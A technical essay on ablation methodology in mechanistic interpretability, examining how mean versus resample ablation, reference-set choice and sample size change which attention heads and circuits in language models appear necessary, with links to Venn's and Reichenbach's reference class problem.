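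The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Head 9 of layer 9, the name mover head from the first example of ablation, received markedly different signals in the two groups. It relied on a signal that marks the second item of a pair when the right name came second, and on more general cues about parallel structure when the right name came first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Miller and colleagues had found that the 26-head circuit was consistently more faithful when the right name came second.

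In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording instead, so which division of prompts matters for a mechanism depends on the model. Grouping by template separates prompts by wording, but if each template allows both name orders, a template's mean in GPT-2 small averages over two ways of solving the task.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests transfer more broadly, using 32 variants of four tasks in three models. For each of 136 pairs of variants, the study found a circuit on one variant and measured its faithfulness on the other, then did the reverse. A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

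Position explained some of the failures. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit found for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list shared more connections than circuits for distant positions.

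For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. This is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads were reused. The broader study compared circuits made of connections, and a head can be used in both formats while receiving its information through different connections. If a head is necessary with one template, researchers have some reason to expect it to matter in others, but much less reason to expect the same connections, positions or faithfulness score.

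## One average, random draws and the number of prompts

Two researchers can agree on the reference set, the token positions and the template, and still insert different values. One may average the activations in the set, while the other draws them one at a time. Even if both average, they may use different numbers of prompts.

### When the average and the draws disagree

Let *f*(*v*) be the logit difference on one task prompt when the component has the value *v*. Mean ablation gives *f*(μ_R), the output at the average activation. Resample ablation, repeated over many draws, gives the average of *f*(*a*(*r*)) over the reference set *R*. The two are equal if *f* is linear, but they can differ greatly if it isn't.

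Suppose a component writes a number *u*, which is always 1 or 0, and a later part of the network only checks whether *u* is at least 0.5. The margin for the right answer is 3 if *u* passes this check and 0 otherwise. On the task prompt *u* is 1, so the clean margin is 3. In the reference set, 60 percent of the inputs have *u* = 1. Their mean is 0.6, which passes the check, so mean ablation doesn't reduce the margin. Random draws insert a 0 in 40 percent of runs, and the margin drops by 3 in each of those runs, so the expected drop is 1.2.

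The results also respond differently to a change in the reference set:

| Share of *R* with *u* = 1 | Drop with the mean | Expected drop with draws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 51% | 0 | 1.47 |
| 49% | 3 | 1.53 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.1 |

Mean ablation goes from no damage to complete damage as the share falls below one half, while the result from random draws hardly changes there. Neither method is always stricter. If a component counts as necessary when the drop exceeds 2, this one is necessary under mean ablation at any share below one half, but under random draws only below one third. With a cutoff of 1 and a share of 60 percent, it is necessary only under random draws.

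For a smooth *f* and activations that don't vary too much, calculus gives the approximate difference:

average of *f*(*a*(*r*)) ≈ *f*(μ_R) + *K*, with *K* = ½ Σ *H*_ij *S*_ij.

Here the second derivatives *H*_ij measure the curvature of *f* at the mean, and *S*_ij are the variances and covariances of the activation's entries over *R*. If *f* curves downward, *K* is negative and draws do more damage than the mean. The difference tends to be larger for a broad reference set because its activations vary more.

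Draws also move the activation further. For a given prompt *x*, the average squared change is

average of |*a*(*x*) − *a*(*r*)|² = |*a*(*x*) − μ_R|² + (spread of *R*),

where the spread is the average squared distance of the activations in *R* from their mean. If the task prompts themselves are the reference set, the first term averages to the same spread, so draws double the mean squared change.

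### One source or several

A researcher who resamples several components at once must also choose whether to take all the replacements from one input or use a separate input for each component.

Suppose two heads both write +1 when John is the repeated name and −1 when Mary is. A later component multiplies their outputs, and the margin is three times the product. The outputs match on every real prompt, so the clean margin is always 3. If both outputs are replaced with those from one other prompt, they still match and the margin stays at 3. If the replacements come from separate prompts, they match only half the time and the average margin is 0.

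Mean ablation also gives 0 here, because each head's mean over a balanced set is 0. When the two heads' values are multiplied, drawing them separately always gives the same average result as using their means, because the average product of two independent numbers is the product of their averages. Both methods remove the agreement between the heads, while drawing both values from the same input preserves it.

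The choice matters more when the researcher ablates everything outside a circuit. If all the replacements come from one other input, the rest of the model carries consistent signals about that input, which may favour its answer. Drawing each replacement separately is less likely to favour a particular answer, but it combines signals that would never occur together.

### The objections to averages and a reply

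Redwood Research's causal scrubbing replaces activations with random draws from those that should be interchangeable under a given explanation. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a component supposedly detects whether the input is even, so the draws for an even input come from other even inputs. Draws for a supposedly irrelevant component can come from any input.

Gao and colleagues based their check of pruned circuits on causal scrubbing, and they summarise three objections to mean ablation from the work on that method. An average can push the model outside its normal activation range in an unprincipled way, it can affect measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. The threshold example illustrates all three. No input produces *u* = 0.6, a shift of two percentage points in the reference set can change the drop from 0 to 3, and at a share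 of 60 percent the mean hides the network's different responses to 0 and 1.

They reply to the first objection that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then they should mostly hurt the circuit's score. Unpredictable effects would add variance and make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is. To reduce the risk raised by the third objection, they rely on their reverse test, in which ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance.

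This reply works better for circuits than for single components. When a researcher tests a circuit, extra damage from an unnatural average counts against her claim, so the error makes the test stricter. When she ablates one component to see whether it is necessary, the same damage could make an unimportant component look necessary.

A search for small circuits can also exploit the replacement values. A comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that if the replacements are fixed at zeros or means, a search can ablate important nodes whose effects cancel. The search selects the combinations of unnatural values that help, even if such values usually hurt. The comment recommends ablating random subsets of nodes, or subsets chosen adversarially to do damage.

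The replication contains an example, though it replaces activations with zeros instead of means. Drori pruned a model on sentences about two people of opposite genders, where the model has to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. He ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it 81 percent on average, so those circuits could not be using the full model's method.

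Gao and colleagues also tried replacing deleted nodes with random draws from pretraining text. In early results, they found this test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. One likely reason is that small random shifts add up. Suppose a researcher deletes 1,000 nodes, and the random draw for each shifts the logit difference independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The total shift then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2.

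If the logit difference is 3 with means, it still averages 3 with draws, because the shifts average to zero. But with draws, the model gives the wrong continuation the higher logit in about 17 percent of runs. If there are only two possible continuations, the average loss rises from 0.05 to about 0.4, far above the 0.15 that Gao and colleagues required of their circuits.

Gao and colleagues say that testing with means is strictly weaker than testing with random draws. That fits their experience, but it doesn't hold for every network. If an activation is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, a later component might work equally well with either value but fail with 0.5. Replacing the activation with its mean would then do damage that no random draw would.

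Random draws also have weaknesses. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that the method can fail to reject a false explanation because effects cancel. For example, if half the draws raise the score by 1 and half lower it by 1, the average is unchanged even though every draw affected the output. A researcher would have to look at the individual runs to notice this.

### Means and draws on the same circuits

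Miller and colleagues compared resample and mean ablation on the 26-head indirect object circuit. They replaced everything outside the circuit either with activations drawn from prompts that contain three unrelated names or with mean activations over 100 such prompts. When they ablated whole components, faithfulness was significantly lower with resample ablation (*p* = 0.00001). When they ablated individual connections, the difference was not statistically significant.

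For the circuit that completes Python documentation, means again gave clearly better scores than random draws when the researchers ablated connections. So random draws made both circuits look worse, but how much worse depended on the circuit and on what the researchers ablated.

The largest difference came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it chose correctly about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead used activations from a sentence about another athlete, both the fully ablated model and the circuit had 0 percent accuracy.

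The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacements carried a signal for a wrong answer. If the researchers had drawn athletes equally from all three sports, a third of the draws would have matched the right sport, and the fully ablated model should have scored about 33 percent again. The score of zero is due more to how they paired the sentences than to their use of draws. Miller and colleagues add that the researchers who found the circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for everything it needs to answer, so the low score doesn't refute them.

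*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison with tighter control over the reference set. Gong and colleagues wanted to find the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small when the three name mover heads are removed. Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backup heads, so Gong and colleagues could test whether a method ranked those eight above the other heads.

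They ranked the 141 remaining heads in two ways. The simple ranking uses the effect of ablating each head in the intact model. The conditional ranking uses how much that effect grows once the name movers are removed. A backup head should have little effect before the name movers are removed and a much larger one afterwards.

They repeated both rankings with four kinds of replacement. The first two, the mean and random draws, came from the same 96 task prompts, pooled over all token positions. The third was random noise that matched the mean and standard deviation of each entry of the activations on those prompts, and the fourth was zero. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

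| Replacement | Simple ranking | Conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Random draw | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Matched noise | 0.699 | 0.963 |

With the simple ranking, the mean scored 0.062 higher than random draws from the same prompts. Scores varied by only about 0.01 between samples of prompts, so the choice between the mean and random draws mattered. However, Gong and colleagues drew one activation per head and kept it for every run, to avoid mistaking a change of replacement for a change in the head's importance. Some heads will have received a more damaging draw than others, which adds noise to the ranking. Averaging over many draws for each head might have reduced the difference.

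The conditional scores range from 0.941 to 0.974, a much narrower spread than the 0.603 to 0.753 for the simple ranking. Part of the damage from an odd replacement value is probably the same whether or not the name movers are present, so the subtraction removes it. A researcher who is unsure which replacement to use may therefore get a more stable answer by comparing two conditions than by measuring one. But these scores come from one task in one small model, and they measure only the order of the heads. Two methods could produce the same order but differ on which heads cause enough damage when ablated to count as necessary.

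### How many prompts to average

A researcher can only estimate the mean activation over all possible prompts of some kind, by averaging over the *n* prompts in her sample. If the prompts are independent and an entry of the activation has standard deviation σ across prompts, the standard error of that entry's mean is σ/√*n*. This is 0.38σ with seven prompts and 0.1σ with 100.

The error in an estimated mean doesn't shrink when a researcher tests the component on more task prompts, because she inserts the same inaccurate mean every time. To reduce the error, she has to average over more reference prompts or repeat the experiment with new samples of them.

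A mean over one prompt is just a random draw, so the sample size connects the two methods. For small variations, the curvature formula becomes

average output with a mean over *n* prompts ≈ *f*(μ_R) + *K*/*n*.

When *n* = 1, this is the result for random draws, and as *n* grows it approaches the result for the exact mean. In the threshold example, where 60 percent of inputs have *u* = 1, the expected drop is 1.2 with one prompt, 0.87 with seven and 0.05 with 100.

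Miller and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the indirect object circuit, whose faithfulness rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven prompts per template, so a larger sample might have raised their score of 87 percent. If the output curves downward, the formula would also explain why random draws gave lower faithfulness than means, but Miller and colleagues didn't test this.

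The trade-off between a narrow reference set and a noisy mean is the one behind the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to choose the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Suppose a researcher wants the mean for one of 15 templates. Within each template the activation has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each template's mean is 0.3 away from the mean over all of them (invented figures). These are the expected squared errors:

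| Prompts per template | Mean over one template | Mean over all templates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.092 |

The mean over all templates estimates a different quantity from the one she wants, so its error is at least 0.3² = 0.09 however many prompts she adds. The mean over one template doesn't have this error, but it is noisy. With two prompts per template, the mean over all templates is closer to what she wants, but with three or more, the mean over one template is closer.

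The number of activations can overstate the effective sample size. Gong and colleagues' 96 prompts have 14 tokens each, which gives about 1,300 activations per head. But activations from the same sentence tend to resemble each other, and every sentence follows the same template, so the standard error of a mean over those activations is larger than σ/√1300. A pretraining mean over thousands of tokens from a few long documents has the same problem.

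### Importance that varies from prompt to prompt

Even with an exact mean, one average effect can hide large differences between task prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit matched the full model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, faithfulness was tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the score divides by the difference between them. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 30,000 percent.

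They also found that the order of the calculation affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then computed one percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores with the same ablations.

A researcher can also search directly for the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used resample ablation to find the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The indirect object and documentation circuits failed to match the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

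*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) centres on this variation. It defines the importance of a connection as its effect under paired replacement. Importance is then a random variable that depends on both the prompt *x* and its altered version *x*′, and a researcher who reports one number is estimating its average over all such pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

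Some of this variation comes from the task prompt and some from the replacement. If a researcher tests each task prompt *x* with several draws *r*, she can separate them:

total variance = variance over *x* of the average effect + average over *x* of the variance between draws.

Mean ablation removes the variance between draws, because every run gets the same replacement. In the threshold example with a share of 60 percent, all the variance is between draws, and the standard deviation of the drop is 1.47, more than the expected drop of 1.2. The figures from Méloux and colleagues combine both kinds of variation.

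They then tested how much the variation affects the circuits that researchers find. They used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They made 100 datasets this way, searched for a circuit using each, and measured the overlap between circuits (again, shared connections divided by all connections in either). The average overlap was 0.561 across their models and tasks.

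They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on a grammar task passed, and its circuits were identical every time. On the indirect object task, the overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for Llama 3.2 1B. When they used new datasets of the same kind instead of bootstrap samples, the average overlap rose to 0.79. Fresh samples of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples, so the two kinds of dataset may have differed in ways such as size or variety.

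Méloux and colleagues also varied the replacement while keeping the prompts fixed. They highlight a case in which the overlap fell to 0.086, but there they changed both the replacement and the way they combined scores across prompts. Other results from the same model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, isolate the switch from means to paired altered prompts:

| Task | Overlap after switching from means to pairs | Average overlap between bootstrap samples |
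|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0.960 | 0.69 |

On both tasks, switching between pairs and means changed the circuit less than a new sample of prompts typically did. For the task about years, the sizes and overlap of the two circuits imply that the one found with means contained all 16 connections found with pairs, plus 12 others.

Switching from one mean to a separate mean for each token position had a larger effect on that task. The new circuit had 33 connections and shared only 14 with the old one. It gave a different answer from the full model on 41 percent of prompts, compared with 19 percent for the old circuit.

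On the indirect object task, the circuits found with these three kinds of replacement had only six or seven connections each. Their predictions differed from the full model's on about 70 to 80 percent of prompts, so comparing the circuits reveals little about how the model solves the task.

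## How far the choice changes which components appear necessary

A researcher can measure how much the reference set matters for one component by ablating the component twice, with the same method but different sets, and checking whether her conclusion about whether it is necessary changes. Published robustness checks usually compare zero ablation with mean ablation over a single set, which varies the method but not the set.

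### What a comparison with zero can show

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical check on five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered the score by 40.6 percent on average, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3 percent. The results varied by 6 or 7 points between samples of problems, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. Zeroing five random heads lowered the score by only about 6 percent.

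*Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on recalling facts. The layer 0 MLP ranked first whether it was replaced with zero, a mean over the task's prompts or the activation from another prompt. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "one" into "two", found little difference between ablating with the mean over the current batch of text and with random draws from a dataset.

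These checks make it less likely that the heads looked important only because zero is an unusual value. But the check on Llama covered only heads the study had already singled out, and it used zero ablation throughout. It would therefore have missed any head that looks dispensable under zero ablation but necessary under mean ablation.

Agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation over one reference set is also weak evidence about the results for other reference sets. Suppose a component writes two numbers and the rest of the network uses only the first. If the mean over one reference set is (0, 3), zero ablation and mean ablation do the same damage. A second set with mean (2, 0) gives a different result because it sets the first number to 2 instead of 0.

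Zero and mean ablation are more informative when they do different amounts of damage than when they agree. A difference shows that the output depends on the constant part of the component's activation, so a reference set with a different mean may change the result again.

### Grammar units in seven models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* shows when a comparison with zero does carry over to other sets. It covers 67 grammatical patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

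For each pattern, the researchers used half of the pairs to find the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most in size between the two kinds of sentence. Each unit is one entry of the residual stream after one layer. They ablated these units and tested on the other half how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation were almost perfectly correlated in the five models with mean activations near zero. Any other reference set with means near zero would give those models the same results. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma 3 4B and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, so GPT-2 XL's results could depend heavily on which sentences go into the average.

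A correlation compares patterns, though, and ignores the size of the drops. The average drops, in percentage points, look less reassuring:

| Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Ablating the selected units did about the same damage either way, but the damage from ablating random units more than tripled, so the evidence that the selected units are special became much weaker. The five models with means near zero should contribute almost nothing to the increase, so nearly all of it should come from GPT-2 and Gemma, at an average of about 14 points each.

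The reference set may explain part of this. It contains the last tokens of grammatical sentences, and a unit's typical value at the end of a sentence may be unusual in the middle of one. Inserting such a value could do damage even if the unit has nothing to do with grammar.

The ungrammatical partners of the same sentences are already in the data and would make a good second reference set. The researchers chose units whose activations differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the two means should differ more in those units than in random ones. If ablation with either mean did the same damage, the units' constant signal for a grammatical sentence would not matter much to the result.

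Even then, the experiment would not settle whether any single unit is necessary, because it ablates one percent of the units at a time (between 675 and 1,310, depending on the model), and changes in individual units could cancel out.

### Whole circuits on six tasks

Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation tests with mean ablation, averaging activations over altered prompts separately at each token position. Besides the necessity score, which compares a circuit with random components, they report a specificity gap. This is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

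They searched for circuits with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the accuracy drops under zero ablation and those under mean ablation, across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit.

| Circuit units | Search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap in points, zero | Gap in points, mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
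| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 0.86 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 0.80 |

With both replacements, circuits of neurons are much more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and MLPs.

Individual results moved more than the averages. The RelP circuits of heads and MLPs in Qwen3 4B had an average necessity of 0.08 under zero ablation and 0.15 under mean ablation. With a threshold of 0.1, they would count as necessary only under mean ablation. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.36 under mean ablation.

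The correlations are also lower for neurons than for whole heads and MLPs. This might mean that smaller parts are more sensitive to the replacement value, which would make group results a poor guide to single components. But the two kinds of circuit also differ in other ways, since the neuron circuits contain hundreds or thousands of units, all inside MLPs.

Each altered prompt in this study is an ordinary prompt for the same task with a different answer. For addition, the altered version of "47 + 63" is another addition problem. For the multiple-choice tasks, it is the same question with the options reordered, and for the indirect object task, the two names swap places. The means therefore keep whatever a task's prompts have in common, such as the signal that a number or a letter should come next.

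Zero ablation did less damage than one might expect, given that it removes that shared signal. Accuracy may understate the difference, because once the model gets an answer wrong, further damage doesn't lower the score. A mean over general text would be a useful third condition, since it removes the shared signal without inserting zeros.

### Changing only the set

Gao and Gao changed the reference set while studying how models learn labels from examples in the prompt. Some labels were words, such as "animal", and others were invented symbols. They kept their proposed circuit intact and ablated the other heads, at first with a mean over prompts with all kinds of labels. In a separate control, they took each replacement from the next prompt in their list.

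That control turned out to test different things for the two kinds of label. When a prompt used word labels, the next one repeated its sentences with the labels swapped, so the next prompt's activations indicated the wrong rule. When a prompt used symbols, the next one repeated its sentences and rule with a different pair of symbols, so the activations could only help.

Gao and Gao then took both the means and the individual replacements from prompts with the same kind of labels. One result for the model SmolLM3 reversed. For prompts with symbols, Qwen's score with only the circuit intact fell from +0.49 to −0.28, while the scores of SmolLM3 and Llama rose. Because the same change of set moved the models' scores in opposite directions, no general correction could have replaced the second experiment.

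When the ablated heads' outputs are replaced with those from another prompt, that prompt has the opposite answer half the time, which does harm only if the heads carry evidence about the answer. With word labels they did, since their separate effects added up to about 10, compared with 3 for the heads in the circuit. Using another prompt then lowered the margin by 0.5 to 0.9 more than using the mean did, which cuts the odds of the right label by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5. With symbols, the ablated heads carried no such evidence, and using another prompt lowered the margin no more than using the mean did.

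Ahmad and colleagues derive how the effect of resampling a single neuron should differ when the draws come from general text instead of matched statements. In a balanced set of true and false statements, half the draws have the same truth value as the original and leave the neuron's signal about the same, while the other half roughly reverse it. In general text, the draws average to the neuron's ordinary activation. If that is near zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

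An invented example shows how the choice of reference class could change whether a neuron appears necessary. The neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and it averages 0.2 on general text. The model's score for "true" minus its score for "false" is 2 × (activation − 4) plus a contribution from the rest of the network, which is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. In the clean run, this difference is +4 for true statements and −4 for false ones, so the model is always right by a margin of 4.

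| Replacement | Margin, true statements | Margin, false statements | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Mean over true and false statements (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Mean over general text (0.2) | −5.6 | 9.6 | 2 | 50% |

The two means lower the average margin by the same amount, so the reference set appears to make no difference by that measure, but when accuracy is measured, the neuron appears dispensable with the first mean and necessary with the second. The general-text mean pushes the model towards "false" on every statement, which makes it get the true statements wrong and become more confident about the false ones. In a real model the numbers would probably be less extreme, because Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off outside the range between the two kinds of statement.

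The evidence for attention heads is less complete. On the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues compared alterations only for groups of heads, and Li and Janson compared two means but gave no scores for individual heads. Pomerants and colleagues compared four alterations, but all four removed the same information. No published study seems to compare the effects of using means over pretraining text, task prompts and altered prompts on individual heads for one behaviour.

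### One head and two answers

In May 2026, a researcher working in their spare time published an experiment on Gemma 2 2B in which the choice of replacement changed whether one attention head appeared necessary. The experiment was about induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. The researcher trained a separate network to identify 16,384 features in the residual stream after layer 12. One of these features activated on the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, as in "Never stop. Never break."

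The researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time to find out which head drives this feature. The test prompts were 2,000 artificial sequences, each with a random beginning, then the tokens A and B, a short gap, and A again. The reference set for the means was the same 2,000 sequences.

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
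| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 seems to supply more than half of the feature's activation under zero ablation, but no head appears to support the feature under mean ablation. Before trying mean ablation, the researcher had half drafted a report of a circuit with one head and one feature.

The researcher attributes the difference in results to zero ablation. None of the model's heads output exactly zero during training, so later parts of the network may respond unpredictably when one does. On this view, mean ablation gives the more reliable result, and head 3 does not drive the feature.

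A second explanation is that the mean over induction prompts keeps the signal the researcher wanted to remove. Every one of these prompts contains a repetition. If head 3 encodes the repetition the same way in each prompt, averaging preserves that part of its output.

Let *c*(*x*) be the head's contribution to the feature on prompt *x*, and suppose that contributions add up. Zero ablation removes *c*(*x*), so the feature falls on average by the mean of *c*(*x*). Mean ablation replaces *c*(*x*) with its mean, and over the same prompts the resulting changes average to zero. If the mean also comes from the position where the researcher measured the feature, mean ablation could not have lowered the feature's average for any head, however much that head contributed.

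Taking the mean over matched prompts without a repetition would help decide between the two explanations. These prompts would have the same length and kinds of token, but end in a new token C instead of the second A. The researcher had already made matched control prompts to score the features, so the experiment might need little more than another set of runs.

Suppose the feature averages 10 on the induction prompts, and head 3 contributes 5.7 of that. If the head contributes only 0.5 on the prompts without a repetition, replacing its output with the new mean lowers the feature by 5.2, or 52 percent. A drop of that size would support the second explanation, because the new mean is no more unnatural than the old one. If the feature stays near 10, head 3 probably doesn't pass information about the repetition to it.

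A null result would not explain why zero ablation had such a large effect. The zeros may have disrupted the network, or head 3 may add the same 5.7 in all text, repeated or not, and the feature may not become active without it. The researcher could test the second possibility without ablation by computing how strongly the head's output points in the feature's direction on both kinds of prompt.

The second explanation also depends on which token positions went into the mean. The published code inserts one vector per head at every position. If that vector is an average over all positions, most of it comes from tokens where nothing has been repeated yet, which heavily dilutes the induction signal. Mean ablation would then have removed most of the signal, and the feature should have fallen.

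Another result from the same experiment fits that possibility. Ablating head 6 with either zeros or means lowered a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30 percent. The mean could have caused such a drop only if it was averaged over several positions or if contributions do not simply add up, so the matched prompts should be compared position by position.

The researcher warns that the experiment covers one model and one layer, uses only artificial prompts, and takes its effect sizes from a single run. The experiment also measures a feature rather than the model's answers. Removing the 50 features most closely tied to induction lowered accuracy on the task by only about 10 percentage points, so head 3 could matter a great deal to this feature but very little to the behaviour.

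### Checking a published claim

To check whether a claim that a head is necessary depends on the reference set, a reader should first write down exactly what that set was. The description should go beyond "mean ablation" and state which inputs were used, how many there were, which token positions were averaged and where the mean was inserted.

Kousar and Zia give this kind of description for their image classifiers. They averaged over the first 256 images in a fixed order and over all positions within each image. Because those images were also part of the test, Kousar and Zia repeated the scoring on 48,000 images outside every reference set, and no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points. This rules out a problem with the overlap, but it doesn't show how the effects would change with a different reference set, because the means still come from the same 256 images.

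The next step is to list what is constant across the set, since mean ablation leaves it in place. For the Gemma experiment, the list would include the repetition, the artificial format and perhaps the prompt length. For Gao and Gao's first control, it would have included the sentences, and writing it would probably have exposed the exchanged labels. Zero ablation has no such list, so Park and colleagues describe their zero-ablation results as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

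The second set should differ from the first in one item on that list, preferably the one closest to the claim. If the claim is that a head detects repetition, the second set should lack repetition and match the first in everything else. Replacing the whole set with web text would change many items at once, and the reader could not tell which mattered. Both sets should have the same number of prompts so that one mean is not noisier than the other.

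The researcher then recomputes the effect of every component, not just the one in the claim, and compares the two rankings. She also needs to count how many components cross the cutoff for being necessary, because the rankings can stay the same while all the effects shrink. Suppose that, out of 156 components, 12 are necessary with the first set, 10 with the second, and 8 with both. The two sets agree on 150 components, or 96 percent, but that figure is inflated because most components are dispensable with either set. Of the 14 components necessary with at least one set, the two sets agree on only 8, or 57 percent.

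Some components would cross the cutoff even if the reference set stayed the same, because circuits vary between samples of prompts. To allow for this, the researcher can split the first set into two random halves and compare the means from each. If six components also cross the cutoff between the halves, she has no evidence that the second set made a difference. If only one does, she can check whether each of the others carries the information she removed from the second set.

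## Rules from probability theory for choosing a class

Comparing two reference sets can show that the choice between them matters for a component, but not which set to prefer. Philosophers of probability have proposed rules for choosing a class since the nineteenth century. They had insurance tables and single predictions in mind, so their rules may not work for activations.

### Venn's patient in Madeira

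The English logician John Venn set out the problem in a book first published in 1866, using the survival chances of a man called John Smith. Venn thought logic gives no reason to pick one of the many classes Smith belongs to, so the choice has to depend on something outside the case, such as how many records we have.

The classes are often nested, like men, Englishmen, and Englishmen from one town. Venn advised dropping Smith's properties one at a time, which enlarges the class, until the extra records no longer make up for the weaker resemblance to Smith.

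This advice fails when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Smith is English and has consumption, so the two figures support opposite predictions about whether living there would help him. Venn concluded that we need separate figures for English people with consumption, and that without them the statistics can't settle the question.

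Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often do better. His method pairs each member of one class with each member of the other, then keeps only the pairs in which both people have the outcome or neither does. If the outcome occurs in a share *r*₁ of one class and *r*₂ of the other, its share among these pairs is

*r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)).

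If everyone in Venn's example either benefits or is harmed, the shares harmed are 0.9 and 0.1, and the formula gives 0.5. Thorn would still prefer real figures for the overlap when we have them.

The same kind of conflict arises with activations. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" is both the tenth token of a prompt and a repeated name, and a head's average activation over tenth tokens may be quite different from its average over repeated names. Thorn's formula doesn't help, because it combines frequencies rather than activations, but the researcher doesn't need it. She can write a few hundred prompts with a repeated name at the tenth token and average over those, whereas an insurer can't produce more English people with consumption. In ablation, the conflict that troubled Venn is therefore usually easy to remove by moving to a narrower set, though it is hard to know when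 to stop narrowing.

### The narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Salmon 1971, *Statistical Explanation*). Salmon points out that narrowness and reliability conflict, since a narrower class usually has fewer records. Reichenbach knew this. He held that a probability strictly belongs to a long sequence of cases, and that speaking of one person's probability is a useful fiction. Practical considerations often determine which class to use.

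A researcher could follow the rule by dividing the task prompts into smaller and smaller groups and replacing each activation with the mean of its own group. The mean squared change is then the spread within the groups, which a finer division can never increase. Here are invented figures for one head:

| Features that all prompts in a group share | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| Only that they are task prompts | 4.0 |
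| Template | 3.1 |
| Template and order of the names | 2.2 |
| Template, order and which name occurs twice | 0.4 |
| Every word | 0 |

The damage to the output does not necessarily fall at every step, because it also depends on the direction of the change. But the ablation changes nothing when the reference set contains only the prompt under test, as in the last row, so a researcher who followed the rule this far would never find a necessary component.

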